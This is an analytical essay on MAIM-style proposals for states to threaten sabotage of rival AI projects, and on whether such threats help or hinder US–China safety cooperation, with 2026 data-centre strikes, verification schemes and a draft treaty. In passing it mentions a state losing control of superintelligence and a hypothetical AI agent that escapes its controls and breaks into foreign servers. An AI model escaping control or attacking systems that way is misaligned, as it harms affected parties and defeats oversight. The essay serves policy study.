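# Threats to sabotage rivals' AI and the prospects for US–China safety cooperation

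## Sabotage proposals and the cooperation they might affect

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and any international effort to make the technology safe depends heavily on their cooperation. Both treat AI as a source of economic and military power, and each suspects the other's motives. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) reports that Washington accuses China of malicious efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, while Beijing accuses Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly. President Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation leading in AI "wins". Yet Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security forum in Beijing in September 2026 that the two countries should build up a dialogue on AI.

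Since 2025 some American analysts have publicly argued that a state should threaten to sabotage a rival's most advanced AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy* and modelled it on nuclear deterrence. They worry that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might use it to dominate its rivals or might lose control of it. Either risk would give rivals a reason to stop the project beforehand. People who want the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety disagree about whether such threats would help or hurt.

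### The range of sabotage

Sabotage of AI, or degradation, is deliberate action by a state to slow, spoil or disable a rival's AI development. It covers a wide range of acts, with spying at the mild end. Spying damages nothing by itself, but an intruder who can copy files may also be able to alter them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats spying and sabotage as related dangers to data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips on which developers train and run AI. An intruder might steal the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), sabotage the equipment, or keep covert access for later surveillance or manipulation.

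As a further step, Hendrycks and colleagues mention covert operations that degrade training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. A developer may not know whether sabotage or an ordinary fault made a run fail, so the attacker can deny responsibility.

A state can also disrupt a rival's supply of chips, power or computing services. The Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, describes AI as a stack of chips, data centres, models and applications, and argues that disruption at any layer can weaken national defence. Its examples include cyberattacks and trade restrictions, which are very different instruments. Export controls are open and lawful under the imposing country's laws, and few governments would call their own controls sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as a way to keep chips from terrorists and other rogue actors, separately from deterrence.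 But export controls can also slow a rival's AI, and American restrictions already bar China from buying the most advanced chips.

A military attack on data centres, or on the power and cooling they need, is the most extreme form of sabotage. It is also the hardest to deny and the most likely to kill people or start a war.

### Capability, proposal and doctrine

Arguments about AI sabotage often conflate what a state could do in secret, what analysts recommend, and what a government has openly said it will do.

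According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Chinese state-sponsored hacking groups have shown that they can enter critical American networks and stay there undetected for months or even years. Groups with that skill could plausibly get into AI developers' networks too. The skill alone is weak evidence that Beijing plans to use it against AI projects, and no evidence that Beijing has announced a policy of doing so.

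An analyst's proposal, by contrast, is public but binds no government. MAIM is such a proposal, although it can be misread as a description of government policy because Hendrycks and colleagues write that it "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". Their claim is about what states are able and tempted to do, and Washington and Beijing could both be in that position without having adopted any policy about it.

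Private proposals can have diplomatic effects. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic and holds no public office, published an essay that called both for slowing China's AI progress and for cooperating with China on the pace of development. ABC News reported that China's foreign ministry responded within days, complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

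A public sabotage doctrine would be a government's open policy of sabotaging a rival's AI under certain conditions. It would normally include a red line, a stated threshold that would trigger a response if crossed. Iran has come closer to this than either superpower. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reported on 30 November that Mohsen Rezaei, chief of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had threatened US-linked data centres in the Middle East if the White House ordered new strikes on Iran. The threat has a target and a condition, but the condition is a military attack on Iran rather than progress in anyone's AI, and an official's remark to a television network is not a standing policy.

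### What American and Chinese official texts declare

Neither the 2026 US cyber strategy nor the sections on cyberspace and military AI in China's latest arms control white paper declare a policy of sabotaging a rival's AI, but both contain language that a suspicious reader on the other side could interpret broadly enough to include sabotage.

The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises to deploy "the full suite of U.S. government defensive and offensive cyber operations", to erode adversaries' capabilities, and not to confine responses to cyberspace. It lists support for the operation to "obliterate Iran's nuclear infrastructure" as a past success. On AI, it pledges to protect American data centres and models, and to "frustrate the spread of foreign AI platforms" that censor, surveil and mislead their users. This last pledge concerns who adopts Chinese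 products, as does the strategy's promise to outcompete sellers of cheap AI. The strategy does not threaten the places where rivals develop AI, but a Chinese planner could notice that Washington boasts in the same document of helping to wreck one adversary's strategic technology programme. The strategy is less new than its tone suggests, since the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of its six pillars mirrors earlier government policy.

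American military texts on AI emphasise speed. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the defence department, issued an AI strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, highlights seven "Pace-Setting Projects", wider access to data and more computing power. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* likewise aims to help its forces "out-pace any adversary". These are plans for getting ahead, but a bid for AI dominance is exactly what MAIM would have rivals answer with sabotage. Better military AI falls far short of the monopoly on power that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, but Beijing has to judge from outside how far American ambitions go.

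China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) has a more defensive tone. The government states that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and that it strikes only after being attacked. It also claims a right to protect its information systems from interference, theft and destruction. It promises "all necessary measures" against cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure and lists "deterrence against cyber conflicts" among the purposes of its cyber forces. A covert attack on a large Chinese data centre would very likely fall under those warnings. The white paper is a diplomatic document, written partly to contrast China with "a certain country" that the government accuses of hegemony, and is a poor guide to what Chinese hackers do.

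Judging by these texts, threats to sabotage rival AI still come only from analysts. This finding does not cover either country's secret plans or their other published policies, such as the American AI Action Plan, National Security Strategy and National Defense Strategy, and China's other plans for AI and defence.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

States have already attacked data centres in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia call this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure, meaning computing that a company rents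 out to many customers. Kahn (2026) reported that the sites went offline and that the outages affected banking and payments.

Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings. The analysts at RUSI doubt that Iran knew whether any of the sites did military work. They suggest three other purposes, which may have overlapped: to harm the Gulf states and American technology companies, to learn about military dependence on the cloud, and to disrupt daily life. About a month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran then declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

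Strikes also hit Iran's own data centres. One in March hit a data centre belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, which The Jerusalem Post described as largely responsible for paying the country's armed forces. On 6 April an Israeli-US strike damaged the data centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which supports Iran's AI platform and other digital services, according to Iranian state media cited in The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Israel had said that it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian universities, but the university's head said in Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning* that the attackers wanted to destroy symbols of the country's progress. An economics professor there told the Associated Press, in Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s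 Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026), that it was "a purely academic institution". Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because the same computers can be used for both academic and military work.

The attacks resumed in July, weeks after a ceasefire. *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026) reports that Iranian state media claimed cruise missiles had destroyed the Amazon site in Bahrain in response to alleged American strikes on a nuclear plant under construction. It adds that Amazon had moved its operations out of the building months earlier. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* reports that Iran gave another reason, that Amazon was supporting the American military's use of AI. By September the Emirates were quietly revising their plans for a 5-gigawatt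 AI data centre, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

These cases show that states will bomb data centres in wartime, but they are much less informative about MAIM. No attacker said it was trying to stop a rival from developing more powerful AI. Sharif comes closest, but the stated reason there was military use by a country far from the front of the AI race. Geography differs too, because bombing an American or Chinese data centre would usually mean striking the homeland of a nuclear power. Vogt and Kollars point out in their article for the Modern War Institute that most of these data centres will be inside their own countries' borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

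### The cooperation at stake

Threats to sabotage rivals' AI could affect three kinds of US–China cooperation, which differ in how much each side must reveal.

Shared safety standards are tests or minimum precautions that apply to AI developers in both countries. For instance, both governments might require companies to check before release whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that would. Each could enforce the rule at home without opening its laboratories to the other.

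Incident reporting requires more candour. It needs an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI incident. If an American company's AI agent escaped its controls and broke into Chinese servers, Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and an early call from Washington could prevent retaliation. Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measures" for modest steps like this that reduce the risk of misunderstanding, and China already uses some of them with missiles. It has a launch-notification agreement with Russia, and in September 2024 it gave relevant countries advance notice of an intercontinental missile launch into the Pacific, according to China's State Council Information Office.

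Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. If the two countries agreed to limit the computing power used to train any one model, inspectors or monitoring devices might have to confirm that a large data centre was complying. China's record on arms control gives grounds for both optimism and pessimism about verification. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the treaty that bans chemical weapons, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. On nuclear weapons, however, China's State Council Information Office holds that transparency should be voluntary and that openness about intentions and policies matters most in practice, which would not be enough for an inspector in an AI data centre.

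Countries can discuss these issues at several levels. Track 1 talks are between government officials, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, and Track 2 talks include only private experts.

Views differ on whether public arguments for sabotaging rival AI make it harder for the United States and China to share safety standards, report incidents and verify agreements. One view is that the threat of sabotage makes agreements possible, because a state that expects rivals to sabotage an unrestrained project has more reason to accept limits. A second view is that public threats damage cooperation, because they lead each side to hide its projects and to treat a request for openness as an attempt to find targets. A third view is that the threats matter less than the two governments' interests and conduct. Its supporters can point to the talks the two countries held in 2026, after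 the sabotage proposals had been published.

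## The case that the threat of sabotage makes agreements possible

Hendrycks and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing to restrain their AI projects out of fear rather than goodwill, because each could sabotage a rival project that went too far. They think the same fear could persuade both governments to open their data centres to inspection.

### Why rivals would consider sabotage

The argument starts with the fear that only one state will have superintelligence. That state could develop weapons faster than others could counter them, perhaps including weapons that neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. If it lost control of its AI, even its allies would be in danger. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, that promises would not reassure rivals. Russia, for instance, would take little comfort from an American assurance of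 peaceful use, because a state that strong could break its word without fear of punishment.

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. A country that started one might turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the think tank RAND, doubts this. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers one country total dominance. If he is right, rivals have less reason to sabotage each other, and threatening sabotage gives them less bargaining power.

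The second step is that rivals will consider sabotage whatever analysts publish. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, because that is their job. Large AI projects are also easy targets. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too big and too hot to put underground easily, most developers have lax security, and the best chips come through a fragile supply chain. On this reasoning, publishing a proposal adds little danger. But the reasoning rests more on incentives than on observed behaviour. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to superintelligence development, asks why nobody yet sees threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, aimed at stopping AI progress. Covert sabotage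 might partly explain this, but threats can deter only the rivals who have heard them.

The third step is to turn the impulse to sabotage into a stable standoff. Governments would say which projects they would not tolerate and set out an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses from covert interference with training runs, through open cyberattacks, to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. A rival could back down at any point. Hendrycks and colleagues would also have states build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. They also want rivals to be open with each other, because a government that can see what the other side is doing is less likely to attack by mistake. The standoff would give governments more time, perhaps years, and could end in a slower,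 supervised intelligence recursion.

A blunter version appeared in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article that announced the paper. It urges the United States to "make clear" that any rival's destabilising AI project will provoke retaliation, and to expand its capacity for cyberattacks. Following that advice would give Washington a public sabotage doctrine. The article is written for Americans, but by the same reasoning Beijing and Moscow would have grounds to sabotage an American project, and it predicts that they would consider doing so.

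### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither gained anything by striking first. MAIM relies instead on pre-emption, in which the saboteur acts before the rival finishes its project and tries to make the project fail. Deterrence theorists call this deterrence by denial. In deterrence by punishment, the rival may get what it wanted but suffers so much afterwards that it regrets trying.

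Critics say MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that retaliation would be reliable or that victims could identify their attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because a developer that expects sabotage has reason to be cautious even if it never learns who was responsible. That seems right, but they also describe early, limited sabotage as a way to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival won't get that message if its engineers mistake the attack for a software fault, so a government that wants to bargain has to give up some of its deniability.

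Mazarr argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides keeping that ability. A nuclear power that waited during a crisis could still retaliate later, but under MAIM, a government that waits may find that its rival has finished its project and can block any attack. Decisions to sabotage would therefore come early and on incomplete evidence. This is dangerous, but it gives both sides a reason to want better evidence.

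### Why a threatened state might accept inspection

Suppose China builds a very large data centre for an ordinary cloud service, and American analysts suspect it is being used for an intelligence recursion. If Washington has threatened to sabotage such projects, Beijing has a reason to allow an inspection. Without the threat, Beijing would gain much less from inspection and would still expose its secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that states will not hurry to set up verification without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage gives them one.

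Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that the threat of sabotage could support limits that states accept voluntarily. A government that pauses its own work needs some way to detect cheating by its rival and to stop it. They consider a voluntary moratorium ineffective because it has no means of enforcement. In their scheme, the ability to sabotage provides that enforcement, first as a unilateral threat and later, if all goes well, as the backing for an agreement. It could also persuade reluctant states to negotiate.

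The paper and its defenders propose several ways to check compliance:

- Location verification would confirm where advanced chips are, so that a state could not quietly move them to an undeclared site.
- AI-assisted inspection would use an AI system to examine activity in a data centre, which could limit how much human inspectors from the other side need to see.
- Joint off-switches would let states halt a dangerous project together, without damaging the building or the power supply.

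In *Superintelligence Strategy*, these measures would gradually replace spying and unilateral sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers such a change, from mutual threats of sabotage to a coordinated off-switch. It treats the threats as a regime that may arise by default but is stable only if each side can both see and damage the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recommends deterrence alongside cooperation, partly because mutual deterrence slows both countries, whereas in a race each tries to slow the other while speeding itself up.

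MIRI's Abecassis considers the argument circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. But the threat is credible only if the state can monitor whether its red line has been crossed, which it may be unable to do without the inspections. He thinks a state could avoid this problem only by threatening other targets, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or assets unrelated to AI. Other states would resist that as blackmail, and any openness they conceded under such pressure would need very close scrutiny.

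The problem is probably less circular than he suggests. Espionage can arouse suspicion without proving that a state has crossed a line, and suspicion alone can make an innocent state want to clear its name. A guilty state is a harder case because it has the most to hide, and a rival with poor information will find it difficult to make a specific threat against it.

Even if the threats work as intended, limits on AI do not follow automatically. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviewed the debate in December 2025. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks MAIM into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

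| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that the dynamic slows AI development by six months or more. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and Delaney acknowledges that the claims affect one another. For example, China may be less willing to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

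According to the review, a Chinese government frightened enough of superintelligence to attack American data centres would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. If it attacked while racing ahead itself, Washington would be much more likely to retaliate. But the argument depends on Beijing fearing superintelligence in anyone's hands. A government that feared only American superintelligence might prefer to sabotage American AI while racing to build its own.

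### Whether rivals could see enough

A government that intends to stop a project before it succeeds has to know how far the project has got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither country could rely on knowing this. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm or more efficient use of data can also produce a sudden advance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it, and that they would have to watch many companies, some with several sites.

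American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence and recommend an attack. They might also miss a powerful new design until it was too late to respond. Espionage is also risky because a spy who can measure a rival's progress may be able to steal its methods and help his own country catch up.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even without MAIM, poor visibility would endanger any race to superintelligence and frightened states would be tempted to attack early. They propose transparency and verification to reduce the danger. They also disagree with critics about how quickly an intelligence recursion could reach superintelligence. Abecassis considers days or weeks plausible, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years, enough time for a rival to notice and act.

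Their answer shows that MAIM did not create the problem, but not whether threats make it better or worse. Imperfect visibility helps their case that an agreement is possible, up to a point, because a state that could see everything by satellite would not need inspectors. But inspections take a long time to negotiate, and the fear that is supposed to motivate them could lead to an attack first. Arnold himself thinks MAIM could work if states track more signs of progress and set clearer thresholds for action.

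### Whether sabotage would cost a racer enough

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on the original paper, objects that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme in response to a threat or ignores the threat and is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Mazarr adds that neither superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

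Abecassis doubts that sabotage would even end a racer's programme. Developers monitor training closely and can restart from a saved version if something goes wrong. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In war games that Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players routinely used sabotage to slow each other's AI but never stopped it, though he concedes that the sample is small. He argues that delay alone seems too minor a setback to deter a state that hopes for world dominance, so the threat would probably have to rest on broader punishment instead of denial, with a much greater risk of war.

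Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival determined to race. Protecting a project against sabotage diverts money and staff from research. Threats aimed at especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, could steer a rival towards safer ones. And a rival that rejects negotiation while fortifying its data centres reveals much about its intentions.

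The objection about equal losses is strong against a threat alone, but weaker when the threat comes with an offer. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values sole possession of superintelligence at 100, and that its project costs 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of success. Racing is then worth 40 (half of 100, minus 10). If sabotage cuts the chance of success to 20 per cent, racing is still worth 10, so the government races on, because stopping alone gains it nothing. Suppose its rival then offers to stop too, under inspection, and the government values that bargain at 15. It would refuse if racing were still worth 40, but it would accept once the threat of sabotage had lowered that value to 10.

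The example works only if sabotage lowers the chance of winning. If, as in the war games, sabotage slows both countries about equally, neither country's chance of winning falls much. Both would still save money and avoid the risk of war by agreeing to slow down instead, but that gain might be too small to outweigh the prize.

The threat also works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage impractical, leaving missile strikes as the only credible threat and producing a "dangerously unstable situation". Some of MAIM's critics want projects to be harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks, partly to discourage anyone from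 starting a conflict over it. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation. For the threat to work, a country would have to leave its most valuable industry somewhat exposed to its main rival before any agreement had given it a reason to trust that rival.

### How exact a red line has to be

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter an intelligence recursion, which is MAIM's clearest red line. Abecassis argues in MIRI's essay that waiting until then leaves the response far too late, because AI able to do all its own research may be very close to AI that could win a war. States would also struggle to tell when the line has been crossed. AI systems take over research gradually, and a rival could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. A model built to write better software will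 often be better at AI research too, whatever its developer intended. Developers can also improve a finished model's abilities in ways they did not foresee.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. If rivals start with a rough line, talks can make it clearer, and limited sabotage can show where it lies if the talks fail. Delaney similarly argues that Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets.

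These examples show that vague threats can deter. Vagueness is less useful in an agreement, because inspectors have to know what counts as a breach. "Reasonable" works in law largely because courts decide what it means in disputed cases, and no court can do that for the United States and China. A vague threat might therefore get the two governments talking, but they would need a much more exact rule before they could sign an agreement that inspectors could verify.

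Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can judge how much of a company's research its AI does. A major drawback is that such a line would also delay useful AI that threatens nobody.

### Sabotage as the penalty for breaking a treaty

The idea of using force to uphold an AI agreement is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in TIME magazine for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI researchers have since developed the idea into a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft proposes a coalition led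 by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it can proceed safely, possibly for decades.

The draft sets limits that inspectors can measure. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 needed, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. This agreement would stop the most advanced work everywhere, whereas MAIM would let countries keep competing as long as none made a bid for dominance.

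Article XII permits sabotage under the name "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules, a member state may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. Unless the matter is urgent, it may do so only as a last resort, after steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must state publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the threat is gone. Other members promise not to retaliate. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, reviews each action and can respond to abuses. Arms control agreements often leave such enforcement unstated, but Scher and colleagues spell it out to make the incentives clear and prevent misuse.

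A threat that enforces an agreed rule differs from a unilateral one mainly in that the threatened state can stay safe by following the rule. Under MAIM, Washington could decide alone which Chinese projects were destabilising and later change its mind, so Beijing might abandon one project and still face a new demand. Under the draft, China would have helped set the limit, which would also bind the United States. A member accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The agreement could also settle in advance what counts as evidence and when an attack must end. These terms address part of the objection that MAIM is coercive, at least for states that sign.

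Much still depends on each state's own judgement, however. A state can begin a Protective Action on its own reading of the evidence, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards. An inspection of a suspected secret site needs the council's consensus, so either superpower could block one on its own territory. In an emergency, sabotage might therefore be easier to start than an inspection. An earlier version, *Article XII*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also required the council to report its findings to a conference of all members, but the 2025 article drops that duty.

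The promise not to retaliate is even harder to believe. If a nuclear power's data centres were attacked, it would be unlikely to accept the attack as legitimate just because it had signed a treaty permitting it. The draft also presents pre-emptive action as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many governments would dispute that training an AI model counts as an armed attack.

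States that never sign have accepted none of this. Under the draft's first article, according to MIRI's *Summary*, members should "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against work on superintelligence outside the coalition. For outsiders, the threat would be as coercive as any in MAIM, with more countries behind it. A member that left would still be open to attack if it later tried to build superintelligence, and it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. A government that doubted its partners would have to think hard before joining on those terms.

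Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They sketch one path towards it, as a hypothetical rather than a recommendation. In the first stage, Washington and Beijing would reassure each other with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. They would also share some information about AI risks and start research on verification. In the second stage, they would set up secure communication channels and confidentially exchange information about powerful AI systems and the location of data centres. The two countries would then have some practice in cooperating before either agreed that the other could sabotage its AI.

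## The case that public threats of sabotage damage cooperation

Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction expect a government under threat to become more secretive and less willing to talk. In a 2025 RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called threats to sabotage AI "unilateral and coercive", a description that Hendrycks and Khoja later disputed. One government would decide alone how far another's AI could advance, and would back its decision with force. The three researchers predicted that each side would watch the other's projects "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

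Their main worry was a war that starts by mistake, but the same suspicion could also disrupt routine safety work. Suppose a large training run in China fails twice in a month and the engineers suspect the cooling system. If Washington has announced that it will sabotage projects it considers dangerous, China's security services will suspect American sabotage. They are very unlikely to let the engineers describe the failure to American officials over an incident channel, even if American developers could have learned from it.

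Public threats of sabotage could damage cooperation in four ways. The threatened government may take them as proof of hostile intent. It may hide and fortify its projects. Officials who favour talks may lose influence at home. And discussion of AI safety may come to look like a pretext for holding a rival back. Each effect needs its own evidence, because any one could happen without the others.

### Spirals and deterrence

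The objection rests on the idea of a security dilemma, which is much older than the AI race. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind. Both can end up worse off even if neither wants a war.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), compared two models of how rivals come to fight. In the deterrence model, war comes because an aggressive state doubts its opponent's resolve. Concessions encourage the aggressor, so the opponent should stand firm. The standard example is the appeasement of Hitler. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. Each knows its own weapons are defensive, assumes the other knows this too, and so reads the other's precautions as aggression. Threats then make matters worse. The standard example is the approach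 of war in 1914.

The models imply opposite policies. A threat that would stop a state intent on conquest may frighten an insecure one into arming, and a government has to choose without knowing for certain which kind it faces.

MAIM relies on the deterrence model, since Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop states that would otherwise bid for dominance. Its critics mostly fear a spiral, and some evidence about China supports them. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching and regard the competition as gradual. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a similar picture. In it, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University points out that China's strategy documents do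 not explicitly use the concept of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields. Lu describes a policy of spreading AI through the economy instead of staking everything on the most capable models. If this is right, an American threat would alarm a government that had not yet made the bid for dominance that the threat is meant to deter. But official documents are weak evidence of what Beijing would do if it found a quick route to superintelligence.

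A pure spiral also requires two states that only want to be safe. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, writes that the military rivalry over AI is not simply a security dilemma, because both countries want to use the technology to change things in their own favour. If Qi is right, reassurance alone will not end the rivalry, and some deterrence has a place.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. MAIM would create both conditions. AI projects would have to stay easy to damage for the threat to work. A data centre built to survive an attack could be protecting either an ordinary cloud business or a bid for dominance.

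Hendrycks and Khoja blame the danger on the race to superintelligence rather than on MAIM, as they do with poor visibility. In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the coercive one, and a rival that threatens to sabotage its project is defending itself. Training a powerful model looks like normal business today and attacking a data centre does not, but they expect governments to find sabotage easier to justify once security officials understand what superintelligence could do.

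The strength of this answer depends on how much damage a threat adds to a race already under way, and that differs across the four kinds of damage.

### Threats as proof of hostile intent

A threat is evidence of hostility only if a hostile government is more likely to make it than a frightened one. MAIM's reasoning implies that both would make it, so a Chinese analyst who accepted that reasoning should learn little from an American threat. He would learn more from what else Washington said and did at the time. The threat would look like fear if Washington also offered to hold back its own AI, but like an attempt to secure the advantage for itself if the Department of War was promising "military AI dominance".

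Americans might also take a Chinese threat against their data centres for a bluff, since, as Delaney points out, China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. That would be dangerous in its own way, but it would not convince anybody of China's hostility.

If threats were hardening opinion in Beijing, Chinese strategists and officials would cite the sabotage proposals as evidence of what America wants. They would also start to blame unexplained failures on sabotage and reject the kinds of assurances they used to accept.

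Chinese scholars have written a good deal about American motives, and some come close to MAIM's subject without discussing MAIM. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) in a Peking University journal, criticises the habit of treating AI like nuclear technology. Su and Jia are particularly wary of comparing US–China competition with the Cold War. They write that the Soviet and American blocs had almost no economic ties, whereas China and the United States depend on each other heavily, and that the comparison reinforces the idea that each country has to win. Some people believe such analogies, but Su and Jia accuse American hawks of promoting the Cold War comparison to mobilise voters and justify a hard line on China.

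Su and Jia's article does not mention MAIM, which had appeared a few months earlier. They also criticise people who use the nuclear analogy to promote cooperation, such as Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who proposed arms control for AI in 2023. Su and Jia would presumably object even more to a threat modelled on nuclear strategy.

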